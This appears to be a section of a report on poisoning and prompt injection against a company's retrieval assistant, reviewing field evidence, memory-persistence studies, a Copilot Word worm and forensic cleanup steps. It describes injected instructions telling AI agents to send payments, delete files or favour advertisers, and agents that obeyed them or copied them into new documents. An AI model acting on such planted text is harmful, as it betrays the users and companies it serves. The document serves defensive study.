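Company policies often have only one authoritative page. Finance, for example, keeps the refund rule in one place so that staff don't follow an old copy, and other departments link to it. This is good practice, but it gives the correct rule only one vote, so one planted passage ties with it and two outvote it. The public test collections have a similar weakness, since most of the original Natural Questions searches in the 2025 benchmark found only one correct text.

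The company could publish the rule on several pages, but then somebody has to update all of them. Suppose the hotel changes its notice period from 24 hours to 48, and finance updates its page, but three departmental guides still have the old figure. The old rule wins by three votes to one without any attacker. Giving newer documents more weight would fix this case but help attacks such as CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG, which present false claims as updates. Xiang and colleagues don't treat timestamps as reliable evidence because an attacker can manipulate them.

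Voting also works poorly when the answer is spread across several passages. Suppose an employee asks whether a room in Lyon can still be cancelled for free. One passage says which hotel chain the company uses in Lyon, and another gives that chain's deadline, so a model that sees only one of them can't answer. On HotpotQA, Dahal and Xiong's keyword vote prevented 15 answers containing the attacker's claim but introduced 15 others. Xiang and colleagues limited their work to questions that one passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into parts and voting on each, but the correct answer would then need enough honest votes at every step.

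### Counting sources instead of passages

Ingestion split the supplier's PDF into thirty passages, and several could repeat the false refund rule. If three of those repeats reach the top five, alongside one passage from finance and one from the hotel group's own contract, the false rule wins three to two when each passage gets a vote. It loses two to one if each source gets a single vote instead.

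The search also has to limit how many passages it accepts from each source. Otherwise, the supplier's passages could fill all five places before voting begins, and changing the count wouldn't help. With a limit of one, a dishonest source can displace at most one honest passage, and the earlier formula applies with k′ as the number of dishonest sources.

The difficult part is deciding which sources are independent. If a travel coordinator copied the refund rule from the supplier's PDF into a staff guide, the guide and the PDF should share one vote. The software can combine their votes only if the provenance record shows the copying. A document that names five authorities to support its claim still comes from one contributor. An attacker with five accounts could get five votes, and Kumar and Sahaym note that the system that issues accounts has to protect against false identities. Anyone can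 register repeatedly on a public forum, so all posts from one forum should count as one source.

Sources also differ in authority. *ConflictRAG* (2026) detects conflicts between retrieved documents and assesses the credibility of their sources, which improved correctness by 5.3% to 6.1% over the best comparable method. For the refund rule, the company could decide that the signed contract overrides all other documents. That would settle the question correctly even if the contract were outnumbered, but somebody has to decide this for each subject and keep the decision current.

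If the vote is tied and no source has priority, the assistant can show both deadlines with their sources and tell the employee to ask finance. The employee then has to make a phone call, but the company doesn't lose the price of a room. An attacker who only wants to make the assistant less useful could cause such ties, and would need just one planted passage for each policy that appears on a single page.

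## How often does it happen outside the laboratory?

In all the tests so far, researchers planted the documents themselves, so the results can show what happens once a planted document is in the store, but not how often other people put one there. Evidence of frequency comes mainly from searches of public web pages and from databases of reported incidents. Neither covers the private document stores of ordinary companies.

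### Injected instructions on public web pages

In April 2026, Google reported that malicious injections in Common Crawl rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Common Crawl is an archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google first used software to search for phrases common in injected instructions, such as those addressed to any AI reading the page. It then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

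Google published this percentage without the underlying counts, so the 32% could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. If one snapshot held 2.2 billion pages and a later one 2.9 billion, the number of malicious pages would rise by 32% even if their share of all pages stayed the same.

Most of the passages found by a simple phrase search were harmless text from research papers and articles about prompt injection. Among the real injections, Google found pranks, attempts by businesses to promote themselves over competitors, and attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and several sites carried instructions for AI agents to delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion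 attempt it examined was unlikely to work. It also saw little use of the more advanced theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

The search is good evidence that people are trying indirect prompt injection on the open web, mostly without much skill. A crawler that fills a shared corpus from the same sites would collect the injected instructions. But the search doesn't show whether any AI system read these pages or followed the instructions in them. It also left out most social media and would miss pages that contain only false statements.

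Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live websites that the security firm Forcepoint found using similar phrases. Two were aimed at AI agents that can make payments. One gave step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and the other directed the agent to a donation link. Another site contained a request for secret API keys. Two others had instructions to write a poem about corn and to insert the word "cows" into summaries. These look more like jokes or protests against AI summaries than crimes.

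Forcepoint didn't publish how many pages it searched, so its ten examples can't show how common injections are. Two of the ten were payment attempts, but that doesn't establish what share of all injections seek money. Sewani also argues that shared templates across several sites suggest organised tooling, but doesn't count the sites that used the same text. People copying an example from a blog post would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two companies' reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

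*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, describes the most elaborate case. A scam page advertising "military glasses" contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported real-world attempt to get past an AI advertising reviewer in this way, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked.

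Unit 42 rates the severity of attacks by what the attacker wanted, because defenders rarely see whether an attack succeeded. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as "critical" even if no AI agent has ever obeyed it. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against malicious web pages, so they may favour alarming examples.

### OWASP's incident data

OWASP's 2026 list again ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk for language model applications. For the first time, OWASP compared its members' opinions with a record of incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Its classifiers sorted 6,639 of them, and the other 1,075 (about 14%) had too little detail to classify. Invicti gives the same figures, but OWASP's announcement (2026) mentions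 only "thousands" of incidents.

Practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the ranking and incidents one quarter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have reached the top ten on incidents alone. Prompt injection's first place therefore mostly reflects what security staff worry about, and is not evidence that these attacks are common.

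Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. The category covers wrong or misleading answers from many causes, including a model's own inventions. If the hotel supplier planted a false refund rule and someone recorded the resulting wrong answer, it would probably be counted as misinformation, because the employee would have no reason to suspect an attack. The incident data can't show how many of the wrong answers came from planted documents.

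Vulnerability databases are also a poor way to count attacks. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's product, has one entry and would still have one if a thousand companies had lost data through it. If a company's crawler copied a false page, the incident would normally get no entry, because nothing was wrong with the software the company had bought.

### Overrated or under-recorded?

The low count supports the view that the risk is overrated. Researchers first described indirect prompt injection in 2023, and companies have since connected assistants to huge amounts of text, yet the public record contains few clear attacks. Google's explanation fits this view. It says attackers weigh effort against benefit, and injection used to be difficult, while the AI systems it fooled often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Google expects attacks to increase as AI systems become more capable and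 attackers automate their work.

OWASP explains the low count by saying that companies fight prompt injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may well be true of Microsoft and Google, which employ people to find and fix such flaws. But a low count isn't by itself evidence that defences work, as Invicti takes it to be, because a lack of attackers would produce the same count. By Invicti's reasoning, no count could show that the risk was small, because a high count would show danger and a low count would show successful defence.

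A third possibility is that attacks succeed and nobody notices. An attack enters the public record only if someone notices that something is wrong, traces it to a planted document and publishes the case. Roughly,

recorded cases = actual cases × share noticed × share traced × share published

Suppose there are three published cases. If companies notice 90% of cases, trace 90% of those and publish 90% of the traced cases, there were about four in total (4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 3). If they notice 10%, trace 30% of those and publish 10% of the traced cases, there were about 1,000. Nobody has good estimates of these shares, so the public record is compatible with both totals.

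The missing cases are more likely to be false statements than data thefts, which may leave a trace in logs. An employee who cancels a hotel room too late because of a false refund rule, for example, may simply blame the hotel, the assistant or an old policy. OWASP's explanation is also less convincing for false statements, because security teams have put much less effort into stopping them.

### Companies, job applicants and litigants

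Many of the known attempts come from ordinary people and businesses with something to gain. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to promote themselves. Clicking a button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations.

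Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools and website plugins make the buttons easy to add. The true number of companies is probably higher, since the review covered only links in email.

The count doesn't show how many people clicked the buttons or received biased advice afterwards. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own Copilot. Unlike a planted document, the buttons put the unwanted instruction in the user's own message, so a model trained to ignore instructions in retrieved documents could still follow it.

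These buttons try to change the AI assistant's memory only for the person who clicks, so they don't reach a shared corpus. The self-promotion that Google found in ordinary web pages could reach one, because a crawler may copy the page into a store that many people use. For the hypothetical company, this suggests a more mundane threat than a supplier trying to steal salaries. The hotel supplier might add a sentence to its guide telling AI assistants to recommend its hotels first, and its marketing staff might see nothing wrong with that.

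Job applicants have a similar motive. In a collection of 196,682 résumés, about 1% contained instructions intended to influence AI screening. Unlike the web searches, this count includes the total number of documents examined, so it gives a rate. An employer with similar applicants could expect about the same rate, but it wouldn't apply to a company's travel guides, whose writers usually have less to gain from influencing an AI reader.

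Researchers have put instructions for AI reviewers in preprints (papers published before peer review), and hidden instructions have appeared in court filings in Connecticut and Brazil. Unit 42 counts the résumé and peer-review cases among the low-impact or anecdotal incidents that made up most of the earlier record. That reasonably describes the damage to a typical company, but an unfair hiring decision or paper review can matter a good deal to the people who lose out.

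| Who added the instruction | Where it was | Intended reader | Could it reach a shared corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 companies in Microsoft's count | Prompt behind a button | Assistant of the person who clicked | Not directly, since it targets one user's memory |
| Businesses in Google's search | Their own web pages | Any visiting AI system | Yes, if a crawler copies the page |
| Job applicants | Résumés | An employer's screening software | Only if the employer adds résumés to a searchable store |
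| Researchers | Preprints | A reviewer's AI assistant | Yes, if someone indexes the paper |
| Litigants | Court filings | Probably software used by a court or the other side | Only if a court or law firm indexes the filing |

Even when one of these documents reaches a shared corpus, its instruction may have little effect. For example, a request for a favourable review is irrelevant when an employee asks what a paper found. A résumé with an injected instruction could do more harm in a recruitment department's store, where several managers might ask the assistant to compare candidates for different jobs.

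### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian claims, and AI chatbots have cited its pages in their answers. This is the closest public example of large-scale knowledge corruption, although it involves the open web rather than one company's document store. A chatbot that searches the web uses it in much the same way as it would use a document store.

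People disagree about why chatbots cite these pages. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, argued in 2025 that the network was deliberately seeding the web with false claims for chatbots to repeat. An article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* the same year attributed the citations to gaps in honest coverage. On this account, a chatbot cites the network when it finds little else on the subject, as corpus competition would predict.

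Both could be right, since NewsGuard's argument is about what the publishers intend and the Harvard article's is about why a search returns their pages. An operator who wanted to influence chatbots would do well to choose subjects that reliable outlets had ignored, so finding that most citations involve poorly covered subjects wouldn't prove that the seeding was accidental. It would show that seeding works only where reliable coverage is lacking, and that publishing good pages on those subjects could reduce it.

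A useful test would compare how often chatbots cite the network for false claims that reliable outlets have covered well and for similar claims they have ignored. If the rates were equal, the volume of the network's pages would look more important than gaps in reliable coverage. Researchers will also find more citations if they ask directly about the network's false claims than if they use a random sample of what people ask chatbots. Asking directly tests how chatbots handle a known falsehood, while the random sample estimates how many people encounter one.

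If the chatbot found the claim through a live search, as a link to a current page suggests, the operator could block the site. Blocking it wouldn't help if the model had learned the claim in training.

### Known harm and missing records

There is clear public evidence that website owners, businesses and job applicants have tried to influence AI systems. Chatbots have also cited the Pravda network's pages, although it is much harder to establish how many people were misled. Only researchers have shown the theft of a company's private data through a shared document, as in GeminiJack. Forcepoint found instructions for payment fraud on live websites, but Sewani doesn't identify anyone who lost money.

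Better records could distinguish between the three explanations for the low number of incidents:

- If few people try these attacks, companies should find few attempts in their logs and few planted documents in their stores.
- If defences stop most attempts, the logs should contain many blocked ones.
- If attacks succeed unnoticed, an audit of old documents should find planted ones that nobody had reported.

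Such an audit would be useful only if the company reported how many documents it examined, how it chose them, and how many planted ones it found. A random sample would be better evidence than a search for familiar phrases, which misses false statements. For each planted document, the company could also report how many prompts included it and whether it changed any answers. OWASP could then distinguish attempts from successful attacks, and wrong answers caused by planted documents from hallucinations.

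A company could also estimate how many planted documents its staff miss by adding test documents with harmless errors, such as the wrong name for a form. If staff reported three of 50, they would have noticed 6%, though with so small a test the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. At 6%, if staff had reported two documents planted by attackers, the estimated total would be about 33. This assumes that attackers' documents are as easy to notice as the test ones, and a careful attacker would try to make them harder to notice.

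## How long does the effect last, and can it be removed?

Suppose finance learns that the hotel supplier's PDF contains a false refund rule, and an administrator deletes the file from the upload portal. The assistant may still give employees the false rule, because it searches passages that software extracted from the PDF and stored separately. People and programs may also have made other copies.

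### Where the copies are

| Copy of the false rule | How it got there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the index | Ingestion split the PDF and stored the pieces | Deleting the passages or rebuilding the index |
| Saved answers | Software keeps answers to common questions in a cache, so the model needn't write them again | Emptying the cache or waiting for it to expire |
| A paragraph in the staff travel guide | A travel coordinator copied it from the PDF | Correcting the guide and indexing it again |
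| A summary on the staff wiki | An employee asked the assistant for one and saved it | Finding the page, correcting it and indexing it again |
| A note in the assistant's memory | The assistant saved the rule after a conversation | Deleting the note for every user who has one |
| A backup | The company copies the document store every night | Excluding the file from any later restore |

The wiki summary may be the hardest to find, because it carries an employee's name and may share no sentence with the PDF. It may also be more influential than the original, since Patil's proposed trust weights would give the same false rule a weight of 0.3 as a supplier upload and 0.6 as a staff wiki page.

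Eric's refund-policy test, in which an outside editor changed 30 days to 180, also covered what happened after the company withdrew the false version. He ran the assistant five times in each of four states: before the change, after it, after the withdrawal, and after a rebuild of the searchable copy. After the withdrawal, the official record showed the 30-day policy as valid, but the assistant still read the 180-day version in all five runs. After the rebuild, it read the false version in none of the five.

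Twenty runs on one invented policy, with simple word matching instead of embeddings, can't show how often companies leave an index out of date. The result follows almost automatically from keeping the official record and the searchable copy separately. But the searchable copy can also become outdated without an attacker, and Eric lists ordinary causes such as a failed rebuild, a blocked queue, a cache that keeps entries too long and a deletion that stops halfway. In the ConfusedPilot tests, Microsoft's Copilot also kept using a deleted report for a while.

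In the exposure formula, "days in the corpus" must therefore count the days until the assistant stops retrieving the passage, which may happen after someone deletes the file. At the earlier rate of 80 affected answers a day, ending retrieval after 3 days instead of 30 cuts the total from 2,400 to 240.

If the questions are spread evenly at random among employees, the smaller figure also means notifying about 230 of them instead of 1,400. But if the company finds the file on day 3 and doesn't rebuild the index until day 10, the assistant reads the passage another 560 times, for a total of 800. Most of the exposures would then come after the company thought it had fixed the problem.

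### What an assistant remembers

Some assistants have a long-term memory of saved notes from earlier conversations, which software searches for notes to add to later prompts. Microsoft found that businesses already try to write to this memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes a related flaw, since fixed, in which a web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when a user asked for a summary. The memory remained across sessions until somebody deleted it by hand.

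In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long planted text keeps working once it is in such a memory. They built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. In the main tests, they added one malicious instruction to one item that the agent read during its first task, and did nothing further. Each later task began with a fresh prompt containing only the new request and whatever the memory system retrieved, so any later effect had to come through memory. The instructions were meant to make the agent do things such as recommend a particular hotel or send $10 to the attacker's account.

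The table gives results for five open-source memory systems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, in sequences of 3 to 35 tasks of the same kind. For the last column, the researchers tuned the wording of the instruction to each memory system.

| System | What it stores | Instruction entered memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed | Same, with tuned wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
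| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 99% of runs | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | A graph of things and their relations | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | Core notes shown in every prompt, plus searchable archives | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Short facts extracted from each session | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | Facts linked to records of whole sessions | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Mem0 stored the instruction least often, perhaps because the model that extracts facts left it out. Extraction would help less against the false refund rule, which looks like the kind of fact Mem0 is meant to keep. Yang and colleagues tested only instructions, so the rates for false statements could be higher.

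The instruction also multiplied, because an agent that obeyed it might save a record of having done so, which later searches could retrieve. With the original wording, 18% to 40% of the tasks that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one of these later copies, depending on the memory system. With tuned wording, the range was 37% to 63%. The researchers didn't try to remove anything, but the figures suggest that an administrator who deleted only the first day's entries would often leave later copies behind.

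Planted text can return even when a search doesn't select it. In one Memora run, the search returned 12 facts, and the system then added the records of seven earlier sessions linked to those facts. One of those records, linked from a harmless fact, contained the instruction. In a Graphiti run, the store held the instruction word for word, but the search results left it out. To confirm that a memory is clean, an administrator therefore has to inspect everything in the store, including linked records, rather than rely on a few test queries.

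In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the effect faded in four of the systems. Letta's agent still obeyed the planted instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later, probably because Letta's core notes enter every prompt. In a further test, Yang and colleagues filled the memories with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack. Letta's agent then never obeyed the instruction in later tasks. The rate for Memora fell to 5%, though its agent still obeyed at least once in 45% of runs. Much as in a document store, the ordinary material competed with the planted text and kept it out of many prompts.

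Each memory in these tests belonged to a single agent. If the hypothetical company gave its assistant one memory for all 2,000 employees, a false note saved during one person's conversation could reach everyone, as a document in the shared corpus can. With separate memories, a false note affects only one person, but the company may have hundreds of memories to check.

### Copies from one Word document to the next

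On 28 July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed that hidden instructions in a Word document could spread to other documents through Microsoft's Copilot. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes an employee who uses a downloaded market analysis as a source for a financial report. Copilot follows the instructions in the analysis, changes figures in the report and copies the instructions into it. When a colleague later drafts another report from the first one, the same thing happens, even if the original analysis is absent.

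Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, after Måløy reported it. In April it released a new editing feature that stopped his original wording, but he got a reworded version through within days. In July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and the next day he reproduced the attack on GPT-5.6. The attack still worked when he published. The Polish news report *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*, from Telepolis, said a further fix was in preparation.

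The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports that the instructions spread only if someone drafts or edits with Copilot at every step, with the infected file attached or selected by Copilot from the user's OneDrive storage. Måløy's disclosure reports no use of the technique by real attackers.

How far such instructions would spread depends on how many later drafts use each infected document and how often Copilot copies the instructions. In an invented example, if three later drafts use each infected document and Copilot copies the instructions 20% of the time, each infected document produces 0.6 new ones on average, and the spread ends after about 1.5 copies in total. If Copilot copies them half the time, each infected document produces 1.5 new ones on average, and there are about 20 copies after five rounds. A fix that lowers the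 copying rate could therefore stop the spread even if it doesn't prevent every copy.

For the company's investigators, the worst consequence is that infected reports are hard to trace. Each report has an employee as its author, and the file may not mention the analysis it came from. According to Telepolis, Måløy proposes that generated documents carry a record of their sources and of the changes the model made. This would help people find the copies, but it wouldn't prevent the copying.

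### Working back from a bad answer

Investigators usually start with a single complaint, such as an employee reporting that the assistant gave the wrong refund deadline. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a tool called RAGForensics that starts from the reported question and answer:

1. Software searches the store with the employee's question and takes the top five texts.
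2. A language model reads each text separately and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. Software sets aside the texts that do and searches again, until it has five that the model considers clean.

Repeating the search matters because removing one planted text can bring up another that had ranked sixth. Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on two versions of PoisonedRAG and on injected instructions, using 50 bad answers per attack on each of three question collections. RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly, wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of legitimate ones and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. Accuracy stayed above 96% when the planted texts contained statements meant to mislead the model checking them.

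The second step finds texts that support the reported answer, so it works only if the report is right. If somebody reports the correct 48-hour deadline as wrong, RAGForensics would probably flag the finance department's own page. An attacker with an employee's login could file false reports to get accurate pages flagged, so a person who knows the subject should confirm the error before anyone deletes anything.

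The complaint may also have nothing to do with an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the flagged texts and asking the question again. If the assistant still gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that the model itself is mistaken. In a company, the investigator would first have to turn off saved answers and long-term memory, since either could repeat the false rule after the text was removed. RAGForensics also can't trace attacks that cause random errors, because it requires a specific wrong answer to trace.

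RAGForensics flags a whole stored text, even though most of it may be useful. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, try to find the responsible words inside it. Using a saved copy of the prompt, their tool hides one passage at a time, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. It then does the same with sentences and shorter phrases inside the passage that mattered most. In the hotel case, the result might be the few words about cancelling until midnight. To save time, the tool first searches the passages for the wording of the bad answer, and may then need only one extra run of the model.

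Cui and Liu score how well the marked characters match the planted ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The tool's average score across six models ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. These scores cover only answers that matched a planted text. With Google's Gemma model on MS MARCO, 29% to 48% of answers matched none, so an investigator would have had no clear place to start. The researchers also didn't test whether the answer stays correct after the company edits the passage and indexes it again, which may change the passages the search returns.

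The finer-grained result is most useful for the travel coordinator's guide, where an editor can correct one sentence and keep the rest. In the supplier's PDF, one planted sentence is a reason to distrust the other eleven pages, so the company would do better to withdraw the whole file.

Both tools can be used only after someone notices a bad answer. In the running example, the passage enters 80 prompts a day, and about 40 answers are wrong if the model follows it half the time. If 1 in 100 wrong answers leads to a complaint, the first complaint comes after 2.5 days on average. If only 1 in 1,000 does, it takes 25 days. A button for reporting wrong answers could therefore reduce the damage more than a slightly more accurate tracing tool, as long as someone reads the reports.

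### Removing it, in order

| Step | What the company does | What it must already have logged |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze | Hides the file's passages from search but keeps a copy, suspends the account or crawl, and stops the assistant from saving new memories | The file, account or crawl behind each passage |
| 2. Trace | Works back from the bad answer to its source, then forward to every copy | Each question, the exact prompt and the answer |
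| 3. Remove | Withdraws the file and corrects the guides and summaries based on it | The sources of each document that a person or the assistant wrote |
| 4. Rebuild | Builds a new index from the corrected documents and empties the caches | The document versions in the index and the passages behind each saved answer |
| 5. Clear memory | Deletes the affected notes, their later copies and any linked records | The conversation and source behind each note |
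| 6. Notify | Sends a correction to everyone who received an affected answer | Who asked each question, and when |

Freezing comes first because it stops new wrong answers within minutes, while tracing may take days. Keeping a copy of the PDF before deleting it preserves the text that investigators need to compare with the wiki and the assistant's memory. The company should correct the documents before rebuilding the index, or the new index will contain the false rule again. Clearing memory comes after the rebuild because an assistant that still reads the old passages could save the rule again.

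Eric's checks that a withdrawal is complete include asking a fixed set of questions to confirm that the system no longer returns the old version, and confirming that caches, duplicates and backups reflect the change. The company should repeat the questions after the next nightly crawl, in case the supplier's support site has the same rule. Blocking only the PDF would let the crawler bring the rule back as a new page.

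A company can't create the logs afterwards, and how long it keeps them limits what it can repair. If it finds the file on day 30 but keeps prompts for only 14 days, it can identify only 1,120 of the 2,400 affected answers. Keeping prompts longer costs money and means more people might read employees' questions, some of which are private. The company could keep full prompts for a few weeks and a smaller record, with only the user, date and passage numbers, for a year. The smaller record would be enough to notify people, but not to trace the exact words that misled the model.

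The correction should give the real deadline and the dates on which the assistant gave the wrong one, since some employees will have passed the answer on to colleagues who never asked the assistant. Someone who relied on the false rule but has not yet travelled may still have time to cancel the room.
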